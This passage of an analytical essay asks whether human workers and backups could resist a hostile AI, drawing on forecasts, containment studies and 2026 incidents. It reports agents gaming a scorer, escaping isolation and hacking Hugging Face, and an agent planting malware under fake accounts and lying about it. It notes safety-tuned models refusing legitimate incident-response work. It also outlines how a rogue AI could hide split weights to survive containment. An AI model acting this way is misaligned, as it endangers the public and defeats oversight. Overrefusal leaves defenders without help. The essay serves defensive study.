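Electricity is a much more urgent problem than chip supply. Without anyone to deliver fuel, repair faults and balance supply with demand, much of the grid would probably fail within days or weeks, so a power-station crew that stopped work could hurt the AI almost immediately. The closure of a chip plant would matter only gradually, as GPUs wore out. At Meta's failure rate, an AI with a million GPUs would need about 91,000 replacements a year to stay the same size.

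### When an AI could manage alone

Heninger's argument no longer holds once an AI can do all of this work itself. In January 2026, Cotra proposed treating that point as a milestone in its own right, partly because people kept arguing about whether "artificial general intelligence" had already arrived. She defined a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human died. She thought such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten.

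This is a demanding standard. The AIs would have to maintain their chips, power supply and buildings. At first they might grow just by making their software more efficient, but eventually they would need new mines, chip plants and power stations. They would have to find substitutes for materials that ran short and protect themselves against dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

An AI would also need control of the necessary machines. If it knows how to maintain a power station but has no robots to do the work, it still depends on people. Cotra expects the gap between having the knowledge and having the machines to be short, since AI companies and their suppliers would have strong reasons to automate. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years. If companies adopted the technology more slowly than she expects, AI self-sufficiency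 would also come later.

In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra described three milestones on the way from machines that need people to machines that work better without them. If *Y*(*H*, *M*) is what an industry produces with its people *H* and its machines *M*, we can write them like this:

- *Adequacy*: *Y*(0, *M*) > 0. The machines can produce something without people, however slowly.
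- *Parity*: *Y*(0, *M*) > *Y*(*H*, 0). Removing the machines would do more damage than removing the people.
- *Supremacy*: *Y*(0, *M*) > *Y*(*H*, *M*). Removing the people would increase production.

Farming hasn't reached adequacy. Tractors make farmers far more productive, but without farmers the tractors would sit idle and everyone would starve. Chess has passed supremacy, because a person helping a modern chess program only hinders it.

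Cotra applies the milestones separately to AI research and AI production, which includes everything from chip plants to power stations. She thinks AI research is already close to adequacy, might reach parity a couple of years after that, and could reach supremacy within another year. AI production would follow once companies had deployed AI widely enough and built enough robots. INDEPENDENCE concerns production, so even the best AI researcher would not satisfy it if it were an AI that still needed people to repair power lines.

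People wouldn't become irrelevant as soon as an AI reached adequacy in production. Suppose it could keep its chips and power stations going alone, but only at 5 per cent of their normal output. It would survive if every worker walked out, but it would lose 95 per cent of its production, so it would have a good reason to keep them working. People would have useful labour to withhold until the AI reached supremacy.

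### The debate between Cotra and Lee

Lee thinks self-sufficient AI is much further away than Cotra does. In the debate, he gave it less than a 10 per cent chance of arriving within 20 years. His median estimate was 50 years, and he saw a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens. Cotra stood by her forecast that it will more likely than not arrive within ten years. Much of their disagreement is about robots.

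Robot hands are one difficulty. Lee says robots are fairly good at dancing and walking but bad at picking up an object without crushing it. The human hand has a huge number of touch sensors and can make very precise movements. Cotra suspects that robots are limited more by their AI than by their bodies, as self-driving cars were. If she is right, better AI could make even existing designs much more useful. Both want to see how robot hands improve over the next few years.

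Lee worries more about repair. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and break after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. Six years earlier, he visited a university where small wheeled robots were delivering lunch. They worked well, and he expected them to be everywhere soon. The company that makes them has grown a lot since then, but the robots still aren't everywhere. He isn't sure exactly why, but suspects that reliability, maintenance and thin profits all played a part.

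For most jobs, Lee expects companies to buy a specialised robot and hire a person to do whatever it can't. Automating 95 or 99 per cent of the work would make each worker far more productive, but the AI wouldn't be self-sufficient, because it would still need people for the rest.

They also disagree about tacit knowledge, such as what chip workers in Taiwan know that isn't in textbooks. Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems on this work because automating it is profitable. A sufficiently general AI could also read the textbooks, do a new job badly at first and improve by trial and error. That would be easier if the AI had enough equipment to ruin some while it learned.

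Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million to a billion cheap, reliable robots once somebody has a prototype as capable as a person. Cotra thinks an AI civilisation might get by with millions of robots and only thousands of people. Lee disagrees, because too many jobs in too many places would still have a small part that only a person could do.

Cotra also thinks a superintelligence might skip most of the robots by developing tiny self-replicating machines, perhaps partly biological. That route would face the same uncertainties as nanotechnology. Lee doesn't rule it out, but he thinks such technology could take decades to develop.

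Both forecasts are informed guesses made without a detailed map of the supply chain. But even Cotra's implies a substantial chance that an AI that turned hostile ten years from now would still need people, and Lee's implies that it almost certainly would.

### How many robots there are

Robot production is growing, but from a small base. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, with production doubling every six months. They warn against reading too much into that trend, because most humanoids can't yet do much useful work and many buyers want them for research or marketing. Manufacturers also made about 570,000 robotic arms, 16 million drones and 33 million wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners.

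New factories take at least six to nine months to build in China, and usually two years or more elsewhere. The parts closest to being in short supply are precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Existing suppliers make enough reducers for only about 500,000 humanoid robots a year, even if all of them went into humanoids.

If demand for robots surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 million to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 million to 10 million plausible. They assume that ordinary human managers and workers run the expansion, and they mostly leave out robots helping to build more robots. A superintelligence might therefore produce more.

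The number of working robots also depends on how long each one lasts. In the long run, a steady rate of production supports a fleet of

fleet = robots made per year × years each robot lasts.

Building 5 million robots a year would sustain a working fleet of 50 million if each robot lasted ten years, 5 million if each lasted a year, and fewer than 100,000 if each lasted a week. An AI that wanted to replace tens of millions of human workers would therefore have to solve Lee's repair problem as well as build the factories.

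### Rebuilding from a small base

A hostile AI might not need to replace the whole economy before killing everyone. Suppose all humans are dead, and one AI, about as clever as John von Neumann, runs on a single chip connected to a solar panel and controls two robots. The robots search houses and data centres for more chips and panels, and each set they find can run another copy of the AI. They also build more robots from scavenged parts and repair one another.

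This AI could keep running if the power grid failed. Many rooftop solar systems shut down automatically when the grid does, but a good electrical engineer could probably rewire one to work without it, using car batteries and other common parts. Solar panels can last about 30 years. The AI could make its chips last longer by keeping them cool and clean, and it would have millions to choose from.

Making new chips would be much harder, but the AI wouldn't have to copy today's supply chain. Companies use extreme ultraviolet lithography because it produces huge numbers of chips quickly. Electron-beam machines draw circuits much more slowly, but they are far easier to build. An AI with no competitors and plenty of time might fill enormous warehouses with them, though no company trying to compete with TSMC would.

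Going from two robots to a million takes about 19 doublings. That would take less than five years if the robots doubled every three months, or 19 years if they doubled once a year. The chip failures in the table wouldn't necessarily stop this growth at either rate. The danger to the AI would be greater at the start, when it had few robots and each breakdown mattered. For the group to grow, each robot would have to add more than one working robot, on average, before it broke beyond repair.

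The scenario also assumes that a very capable AI can run on one chip. If it needed a whole data centre, a few solar panels couldn't power it, and it might lose power long before its robots could prevent that. An AI might need much less hardware than today's systems, but nobody knows how much less.

If the AI can rebuild this way, killing everyone would no longer be suicide for the AI, but it would still be risky, and riskier if some people survived. Survivors could easily smash two robots and a solar panel, and even after several years of growth the AI might have only a few thousand robots to defend itself. A backup that kept people alive could therefore matter in this scenario, even if none of them knew how to run a chip plant.

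### Getting people to do the work

The simplest way for an AI to get human labour is to pay for it. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez in September 2025, Kokotajlo predicted that superintelligences would begin by using the human economy. They would pay millions of people to work in their factories and special economic zones, and buy or convert car plants to make robots. Unskilled workers could hold up their phones, and the AI would tell them where each part goes. He thinks that once robots do most of the work, the robot economy could in principle double every few weeks, since grass can do that with sun and a little water.

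Most of the workers in this plan would have no reason to refuse, because they would have well-paid jobs and might not know that the AI was hostile, or even that they were working for an AI. Heninger argues that people would notice an AI practising to run its own supply chain, but they would be less likely to notice if the practice looked like ordinary business.

The AI could also force people to work. Nazi Germany made prisoners build V-2 rockets in an underground factory under horrific conditions. Some prisoners sabotaged the rockets, and guards hanged those they suspected of sabotage, but the factory still produced thousands. An AI that could watch every worker through a camera might catch more saboteurs, but it would need guards, and at first those would probably be human too.

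Cotra thinks an AI could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control while it still relied on humans for important physical tasks. Kings, too, have always depended on farmers to feed them. The AI would need to be self-sufficient only before it killed the last humans, which is why RAND's extinction report listed the ability to operate without human maintainers as a requirement.

INDEPENDENCE can therefore be false without giving humans a way to win. If it is false, though, the AI has a reason to keep many people alive, at least for a while.

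### Skill or refusal?

An AI that could direct workers through earpieces would weaken the case for preserving human skills. Lee accepts that an AI could one day run a society in which people wear cameras and do exactly what a voice tells them. He thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can replace those people, though he hopes nobody would put up with it. The AI would need people for physical work but would need little of their expertise, so a retired engineer who remembered how to run a power station would have little more bargaining power than anyone else who could turn a valve.

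Expertise would still matter for jobs that are hard to explain. An AI could tell a beginner which two pieces of metal to weld, but the first few welds would probably be bad. Skilled workers may also be better at sabotage, since they know which mistakes would look accidental.

The main advantage of skill is that it makes refusal easier to organise. If a job takes *k* workers and *N* people are able to do it, the job stops only if the share who refuse is greater than

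1 − *k*/*N*.

Suppose a power station needs 50 workers. If only 200 people nearby know how to run it, it closes once more than 75 per cent of them refuse to work. If an AI can coach any of 100,000 local adults through the job, it closes only if more than 99.95 per cent refuse. The 200 skilled workers might know one another and could perhaps agree to stop work, but 100,000 people almost certainly couldn't, especially if the AI paid well or threatened people's families.

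The same calculation applies to the whole world. If an AI needed 30 million workers and could train any of the roughly five billion people of working age, about 99.4 per cent would have to refuse to leave it short of workers. Cotra wants researchers to track how many people AI systems need, because the danger grows as the number falls. Once the number is down to thousands or hundreds, a few defectors or coerced workers might be enough.

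People should therefore have the most leverage in jobs where the AI can't easily replace them and would quickly miss them. Power-station crews fit this description better than chip engineers, who have rarer skills but whose absence might not matter much for a year or two. But hospitals and homes need electricity too, so a power-station strike would also hurt people.

A strike lasts only as long as the strikers can live without what they have shut down. Crews whose families have food and a working well can hold out longer than crews who depend on the AI's supermarkets. So securing independent supplies of food and water may be the most useful preparation for a refusal to work.

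### A guardian that no longer needs workers

This assumes that the AI still needs human labour. A rival AI running on stolen computing time would probably need many people, at least at first. A guardian AI might not after 20 years of service, because people could have spent those years removing its need for them.

People would have had good reasons to replace human maintenance workers with robots. An AI that protects everyone from pandemics and cyberattacks shouldn't stop working because of a strike or a flu outbreak, and robots may do the maintenance more cheaply and safely. Each replacement would seem to make the AI more reliable. The AI would also have practised chip-making and grid repair openly, because that was its job. Heninger hopes that people would notice an AI testing these skills, but noticing wouldn't help if they had asked it to do so.

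Meanwhile, human skills would decline. If the workers in a trade are spread evenly between the ages of 25 and 65 and nobody new joins, half of them will have retired after 20 years. The rest may not have used the equipment for a long time. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) imagine an attack in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* in which an adversary or a rogue AI hijacks robots and damages infrastructure. They warn that there might be too few trained people to do the repairs if robots had taken over much of that work.

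A rival might benefit from the guardian's robots too. Vermeer and colleagues describe the possibility that a software update could make millions of robots serve a hostile AI. A rival that hacked into them could very quickly gain its own workforce and stop needing human workers, without building any factories.

People could slow this down by deciding which jobs a guardian may automate. For example, they could keep human crews at power stations and require them to do the work regularly without the guardian's help. This would cost money every year, and each year without a hostile failure would make it look more wasteful. The crews would also have to do the hard parts of the job, because a crew that only presses a button when the guardian asks would be easy to replace with a robot or someone following instructions through an earpiece.

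## Attackers that are weak, early, divided or damaged

The fourth premise, WHOLENESS, requires a whole attacker, and even a hostile AI with its own robot workforce might not be one. Human skills might matter against a partial attacker even if they would be useless against a whole one.

An AI might not have time to hide until it is whole, even if that would be sensible. Ross Gruetzemacher, who studies how to respond when people lose control of an AI, notes that a system may take significant risks if it knows its developers will soon replace it.

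### How an attacker can fall short

A hostile AI might be less capable than people assumed. It could be able to break into a company's network but not to hide there. A network administrator who knows what her systems normally do might notice an account that no one on staff created, and close it. She might not try to stop the attack if she assumed she was facing a superintelligence.

An AI can also be superhuman at some tasks and poor at others, as KataGo was when it missed the rings around its stones. It might write excellent malicious code but misunderstand what the code would achieve. A person doesn't need to program as well as the AI to run a suspicious program on a disconnected computer and watch what it does.

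A newly escaped AI would probably run at first on computers that other people own. Those computers keep logs, run up bills and can be switched off. An investigator who can trace a payment or a connection to a particular building might not have to search the whole internet.

Other AIs might oppose the attacker, or some of its own copies might refuse to cooperate. The most useful people would then be those who can run a friendly AI on their own hardware and check whether it is telling the truth. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) discusses two proposals by RAND's Michael Vermeer for fighting an AI with other software. One is a "hunter/killer" AI that would find and delete the hostile AI. The other is "digital vermin", programs that would spread quickly and use up the computing power the hostile AI needs. Vermeer isn't sure the vermin could compete. Gruetzemacher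 thinks the hunter would probably have to be as unconstrained as the AI it was hunting, so people might end up with two dangerous AIs.

A fight with the guardian could also leave an attacker with only a fraction of its computing power. If an AI ran a million copies of itself and lost 90 per cent of its chips, it could run 100,000 copies at full speed, or a million at about a tenth of the speed. Electricians who know how to restore power to hospitals while keeping the data centres disconnected could stop it from regaining what it lost. Without them, a region might have to choose between going without electricity and restoring power to the AI's data centres too.

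An attacker with one of these weaknesses may still be very strong in other ways. For example, an AI that has lost most of its chips could still be extremely persuasive, and it would have good reason to try to influence the electricians.

### Gruetzemacher's matrix

Gruetzemacher sorts hostile AIs by their strategic capability and by their entrenchment. This gives four cases.

| | Low entrenchment | High entrenchment |
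|---|---|---|
| **High capability** | *Self-exfiltration window*: an AI that has recently escaped and still depends on computers and networks that people can identify | *Entrenched rogue AI*: a sophisticated, power-seeking AI that actively resists human control |
| **Low capability** | *Nuisance rogue*: an AI that may resist shutdown and could do significant harm, but isn't a serious challenge to contain | *Replicating swarm*: many modestly capable agents that copy themselves across cloud servers and consumer devices |

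He matches these cases to increasingly drastic ways of containing the AI, from isolating a single system to shutting down power grids.

Only the entrenched rogue AI comes close to being a strong, established, united and undamaged attacker. Gruetzemacher expects it to prepare for attempts at containment, and it may control money or physical assets. But it could still be less than a superintelligence. The matrix also has no category for divided or damaged attackers, so an entrenched AI that had just lost half its data centres would be classified the same way as before.

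A capable guardian that turns hostile is an entrenched rogue AI from the start. It skips the self-exfiltration window because people have already given it everything an escaped AI would have to steal.

A new rival probably starts with low entrenchment, either as a nuisance rogue or in the self-exfiltration window, depending on how capable it is. It could then become harder to remove by copying itself widely, or it could defeat the guardian and take over its systems, which would make it an entrenched rogue AI almost at once. The more deeply people embed their guardian, the more a rival gains by capturing it.

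A guardian that is entrenched but not very capable doesn't fit the matrix so well. A swarm is hard to remove because people might have to clean its copies off millions of devices. A mediocre guardian that runs a city's water supply might occupy one known building. People would hesitate to switch it off because they need the water, but a crew that can run the pumps by hand would largely solve that problem. A human backup is therefore likely to be more useful against a weak guardian than against a swarm, even though both are highly entrenched.

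Gruetzemacher has a separate matrix for accidents, which includes "slow capture", in which people come to depend on AI in many critical sectors over several years, lose their own skills and stop supervising it properly. No AI has to be hostile for this to happen. But if a guardian later turned hostile, it would be much harder to replace than when people first installed it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

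In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that can take many actions by itself to complete a task. OpenAI was testing how well these agents could find and exploit software flaws, and it had turned off some of their safeguards for the test.

The agents weren't trying to take power. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks, so they looked for a way to fool the automated scorer. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which they hoped would reveal how the scorer worked.

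The agents may not have needed to attack anyone. Within hours, they had worked out the answers the scorer checked for, but they believed it would also check how they had found them. METR understands that OpenAI hadn't implemented this second check, so the agents could have submitted the answers and passed. They were skilled enough to break into another company, but they did it because of a mistaken guess about their own test.

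OpenAI had several chances to stop them earlier. The dates up to 11 July and after 16 July come from OpenAI's technical report, published in August.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents get around OpenAI's restrictions and reach the internet. An internal team notices some of this activity at about the same time. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to the hacking test but advise that they don't need to stop the test. |
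| 5 July | Another alert follows an outage. OpenAI takes the affected service offline and makes repairs. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again. |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems. |
| 13 July | Hugging Face's security team cuts off network access. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in, without knowing who was responsible. |
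| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate activity on its own systems. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and begins containing them. |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model mainly responsible. |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed or failed to act on several of these signs. In the most telling case, the June alert, the monitoring tool worked and staff correctly identified the source of the activity, but misjudged how much it mattered.

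At Hugging Face, an AI system that sorts security alerts first drew attention to the attack, but not immediately. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* explains that several security tools had produced warnings, but nobody put them together to see the whole attack while it was happening. Once the agents had begun running commands on one of Hugging Face's servers, they took less than 13 hours, over a weekend, to gain administrator-level access to several groups of servers. Hugging Face later improved its alerts so that a serious warning would reach someone within minutes on any day.

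It isn't clear how much the defenders contributed to ending the attack. The agents' last recorded action came after Hugging Face cut off network access, but the attack was already shrinking before the cutoff. Recorded actions fell from 7,677 on 11 July to 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July. METR found that many of the agents' runs had ended on 12 July, for reasons it doesn't know.

OpenAI learned partly by accident that it was responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face. On 17 July, it had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. Three days later, its investigators found Hugging Face login credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face again so that it could cancel them. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. Each company had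 been investigating one side of the same attack, and they discovered this only by talking to each other.

Both the defence and the investigation relied heavily on AI. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face says its AI agents analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, but they refused much of the work because their safety rules treated an investigator like an attacker. Hugging Face switched to a model that it could run on its own computers, made by the Chinese company Z.ai. It now advises other organisations to have such a model tested and ready before an attack.

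The same advice applies to a human backup. If people need AI to understand an attack at this speed, they may need more than paper manuals and trained crews. They may also need a modest AI that doesn't depend on the guardian, and operators who know how to run it and check its answers. METR's investigators had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

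The attackers weren't completely united either. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, a copy of METR's report on the LessWrong forum, discusses one agent that judged the attack malicious and decided not to take part. But on the afternoon of 11 July, the vast majority of the agents using the message board were participating. A few refusals didn't stop the others from attacking, and people relying on division among AIs would need many more agents to refuse, or at least one to warn them.

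### Fake reviewers and a real student

Later the same month, a smaller attack failed because people looked closely at some code. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, was testing AI agents on a hacking exercise with a simulated company network. It had deliberately given them internet access and turned off some safeguards. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised actions on the real internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Most belonged to a few related chains of behaviour by one Mythos 5 agent, so they weren't 19 separate attacks.

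In the most serious case, that agent spent about 34 hours trying to add malicious code to a real open-source project, whose code anyone can read and suggest changes to. It reasoned that this would help it reach a computer in the exercise, but the project had nothing to do with AISI or the test. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) describes the agent's reasoning as wrong at every step, though it carried out the plan skilfully.

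AISI credits a human maintainer, one of the people who look after the project, with refusing the code, but a bystander raised the alarm first. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, noticed malware in the proposed change and publicly warned the maintainer. The agent denied the accusation, rewrote the code to hide the evidence and used a second fake account to vouch for the first.

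Demir didn't know he was arguing with an AI. Two apparently independent people disagreed with him, so he began to doubt his conclusion. He ran the code in an isolated environment and used Anthropic's Claude to help evaluate it. The code was malicious, and the maintainer rejected the change.

The agent was probably winning the argument until Demir ran his test. It could invent any number of supporters, but they couldn't change what the code did. A human backup could likewise train people to settle important questions with a physical check, especially when everyone they hear from online agrees.

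However, nobody had given Demir the job of reading that code, and a project without such a careful bystander might have accepted it. His warning also didn't stop the agent, which produced three versions of its malicious code, replacing each one after someone exposed it. An attacker that can keep trying with almost no effort needs only one reviewer to make a mistake.

Scientific American reports that the agents' behaviour was more severe than AISI had anticipated. AISI is also unsure how far the model understood that it was dealing with real people, according to a passage Willison quotes.

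*New AISI Report Details How GPT-6 Astra Turned CTF Challenges* (Gooding, 2026) describes a later, similar attempt by a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. During another AISI test, it used fake accounts to try to plant malicious code in open-source projects, which this time were simulated.

### How much the incidents prove

None of these systems was close to a superintelligence. They misunderstood their own tests, and Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. A superintelligence would presumably make fewer mistakes, and it might notice a suspicious student before he discovered the attack.

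The agents also had limited aims. A Hugging Face employee told Forlini that whenever an agent sent a destructive command to the company's cloud service, it used a setting that only simulated the result. So the defenders never had to restore systems that an intelligent opponent was trying to destroy. An equally capable attacker that wanted to harm people would have been much harder to deal with.

The tests could also make the incidents look more alarming than ordinary use would be, because the developers and AISI had turned off safeguards that the public versions have. But this is less reassuring about a guardian that turned hostile, since it might not keep its safeguards on.

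Counting known attacks can also overstate how often attacks fail, because successful ones may stay secret. Suppose AIs launch 100 attacks, of which 50 succeed and 50 fail. If people discover 45 of the failures but only five of the successes, they will think that 90 per cent of attacks fail, rather than 50 per cent.

This problem is less serious for AISI's results than for claims about AI attacks in general, because AISI went back over all 122 runs and counted what the agents had done. In any case, the Hugging Face attack did not fail, since the agents got in and took private data before anyone stopped them.

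The incidents show that an AI can attack real organisations while it is still a partial attacker. We can't infer from them what share of future attackers will be partial, because no whole attacker could have existed in 2026. Someone who expects a sudden jump to superintelligence could accept these reports in full and still expect the next serious attacker to be whole.

### How long the opening lasts

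A hostile AI that starts out limited may not stay limited. Gruetzemacher describes the self-exfiltration window as small. It closes once the AI has spread out and has spare infrastructure, so switching off one data centre no longer stops it.

If an escaped AI begins with *c* chips, needs *C* to be safe and doubles its supply every *d* days, the window lasts for

*T* = *d* log₂(*C*/*c*).

People have to notice the AI, find it and disconnect it before it gets the chips it needs. Suppose it starts with 1,000 stolen chips and needs 100,000, spread over many places. Its supply would have to double about 6.6 times. That would give people about a week if the supply doubled every day, 20 days if it doubled every three days and more than six months if it doubled every month.

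OpenAI's response gives a rough idea of how quickly people might react. OpenAI discovered that it was responsible nine days after its agents first broke into Hugging Face's production systems, and completely stopped using the main model 14 days after the break-in. That would have been too slow against the AI that doubled every day, but fast enough against the one that doubled every three days. If OpenAI had stopped the tests after the alert on 27 June, it would have acted two weeks before the break-in.

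OpenAI could also stop the models once it knew what they were doing, because they were running on its own computers. If an escaped AI were running on servers in several countries, finding them all would take longer, and some owners might refuse to help.

A damaged attacker can recover too, and how long that takes depends on the damage. If someone has only disconnected a data centre, the AI regains its computers as soon as somebody reconnects them. If the chips have been destroyed, it may have to wait months or years for replacements. So it matters whether the people guarding the switches can hold out, and whether anyone is still making chips.

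Stopping one attacker can also leave an opening for another. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found digital keys that the earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access to part of OpenAI's system without repeating the earlier agents' work. A second hostile AI could likewise start out stronger if people didn't clean up thoroughly after the first.

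The period when an attacker is still weak may get shorter each year as models become more capable. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the independent investigators calls the incident a major warning shot and thinks it might be the last one people get. It would be the last if the next serious attackers were much better at hiding. But even then, a new rival would have to start with little infrastructure, unless it could immediately seize somebody else's.

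A guardian AI that turned against people wouldn't have that weakness. If it were capable and already ran the power stations, people might have no chance to stop it unless another AI damaged it or they could cut off its power themselves.

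## Shutting the machines down and living without them

Cutting off an AI's power is probably the most direct use of a human backup. An electrician doesn't need to know what an AI is planning to disconnect the building it runs in. But a hostile AI might run in thousands of buildings, and anyone who shut them all down would have to live without the other services those buildings provide.

### What officials could shut down

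Gruetzemacher ranks what an AI needs to survive by roughly how much people would suffer from losing it. From least to most suffering, the list runs data centres, networks, robots, production and power. He thinks an AI needs all five to operate around the world, though some of them might be enough to sustain it in one region.

He then sorts the possible responses into three classes.

| Class | What officials do | Likely harm from the response |
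|---|---|---|
| 0 | Isolate particular systems, up to one whole data centre | Disruption at a single site |
| 1 | Shut down groups of data centres, cut parts of the network, disable robots | Severe economic damage and broken supply chains |
| 2 | Shut down power and production over large areas | Loss of medical care, food and water, possibly for billions of people |

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in would probably count as Class 0, because the company stopped its own models and nobody had to restrict the wider network. Gruetzemacher expects a big jump from Class 0 to Class 1. An AI that has escaped from one data centre has probably spread to many, so officials could seldom stop it by closing just two or three.

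For accidents, he recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that halt stock trading when prices fall too fast. A hostile AI would adapt to the response, so he wants people to escalate deliberately and keep each measure in place until they have checked that the AI is gone. An automatic Class 2 shutdown would also be dangerous because a false alarm could cause a catastrophe, and a hostile AI might set off the alarm on purpose. But he allows that the people who control the infrastructure may need standing orders to shut it down themselves if officials can't reach them.

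Even Class 0 takes some practical skill. Large data centres usually have batteries and diesel generators, so a crew that opens the main breaker also has to stop the generators or wait for the fuel to run out. The crew would then have to stay nearby in case somebody, perhaps a contractor the AI had hired, came to switch everything back on.

### Why the AI might come back

Containment stops an AI from acting without deleting it. Gruetzemacher warns that relaxing containment before removing the threat "essentially resets the clock". The AI would have its computers back, and it would know why its first attempt had failed.

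He says an AI could prepare for this by splitting up its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and hiding the pieces on people's phones and computers, along with a small program that reads the news. When the program found signs in the news that officials were lifting restrictions, it would reassemble the AI and restart it.

Clearing out such an AI could be extremely difficult. Suppose it splits itself into *k* pieces and hides *m* copies of each piece. If people wipe each device with probability *w*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one copy of every piece survives is

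P = (1 − *w*^*m*)^*k*.

If the AI were split into 100 pieces with 1,000 copies of each, and people had a 99 per cent chance of wiping any given device, there would still be a 99.6 per cent chance that at least one copy of every piece survived. People would do much better if they could find a pattern that revealed all the infected devices at once.

The surviving AI would be much weaker at first. Gruetzemacher accepts that running it across scattered consumer devices might take too much computing power and cause long delays. The AI would need to get back into data centres, so people might have a second chance to stop it if they were watching for its return.

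He suggests that the surest solution is to keep some of the restrictions permanently. People could restore electricity but leave the networks disconnected, or replace all the network and computing equipment. He doubts they would do either unless the damage had been close to existential, because the AI would stay quiet and people would be strongly tempted to reconnect. A less drastic measure would be to restart computers in a "safe mode" with limited functions while specialists examined them.

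The order in which people restore services matters. A crew that cut a region's power to stop an AI could disconnect the networks before turning the power back on. Homes would have light and heating again, and the AI's copies would have more trouble finding one another.

### Vermeer's global options

RAND's Michael Vermeer told Vox that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" when they discuss stopping a rogue AI. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three of them: electromagnetic pulses, an internet shutdown and specialised AI. Vermeer assumed that the hostile AI had spread or would soon spread around the world, could keep running without human maintainers and posed an imminent, catastrophic threat. He considered only methods that the United States might be able to use alone, at short notice and worldwide.

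A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse, which can damage electronics far below. The voltage it creates in a short wire is roughly

*V* = *E* × *ℓ*,

where *E* is the strength of the electric field and *ℓ* is the length of the wire. At a peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, a one-centimetre antenna would pick up about 500 volts, which could destroy small components connected to it. However, a metal-clad building with no windows weakens the field about tenfold, so the same antenna inside it would pick up only 50 volts. Vermeer thinks that large data centres may be particularly well shielded.

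The field from each explosion would exceed 75 per cent of its peak strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of South Korea. Covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The atmosphere would need time to recover between explosions. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

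The pulses might also hurt people more than the AI, because they could wreck long power lines and ordinary electronics while leaving shielded computers and robots intact. People would then have to fight the AI without electricity or telephones. Vermeer concludes that electromagnetic pulses may not be a viable option, and that officials who knew where the AI was running would do better to cut the power to those data centres or that region.

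Shutting down the internet would be less destructive, but nobody has a single switch for it. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

- *Routing.* Network operators use the border gateway protocol to announce which addresses they can reach. If the largest operators all withdrew their announcements at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But many of these companies are probably outside the United States, and the AI might set up new routes through equipment it controlled.
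- *Names.* The domain name system translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine of the twelve have their headquarters in the United States. If they all shut down, most lookups would probably fail after a day, once stored copies had expired. An AI could avoid the problem by using the numerical addresses directly.
- *Cables and exchanges.* Disabling the 10 to 20 largest internet exchanges and some important groups of undersea cables could disrupt most traffic. A full physical shutdown would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and satellites and private cables would still carry some data.

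Any of these might slow the AI's spread or make it harder for its copies to coordinate, but none would remove it. The people hunting for it would also lose the internet, so they would need another way to organise themselves, such as radios and paper procedures.

The remaining option is specialised AI, such as the hunter/killer AI and digital vermin that Gruetzemacher discusses. Vermeer points out that a hunter/killer AI could have whole data centres to itself, while a rogue AI might have to steal computing time from scattered machines. He considers this option more likely to work than the others, but highly speculative.

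Vermeer's overall conclusion is that existing tools are unlikely to stop an AI that has already spread worldwide, so preventing that situation is essential. This is a serious problem for anyone who expects to "just pull the plug". But he chose an unusually difficult case, and he deliberately left out local measures such as cutting power to individual data centres. He also writes that governments would have more options if they had coordinated with other countries beforehand. His study therefore gives little reason to expect a last-minute global shutdown to work, but it doesn't rule out a local or well-prepared one. (Gruetzemacher reviewed the study before publication and builds on it in his own framework, so their agreement isn't independent evidence.)

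### The Robot Insurgency exercise

Other RAND researchers have tested how officials might handle this kind of crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency, each with different participants. The 50 participants, including 17 current or former government officials, played senior members of the US National Security Council and had to recommend a response to the president.

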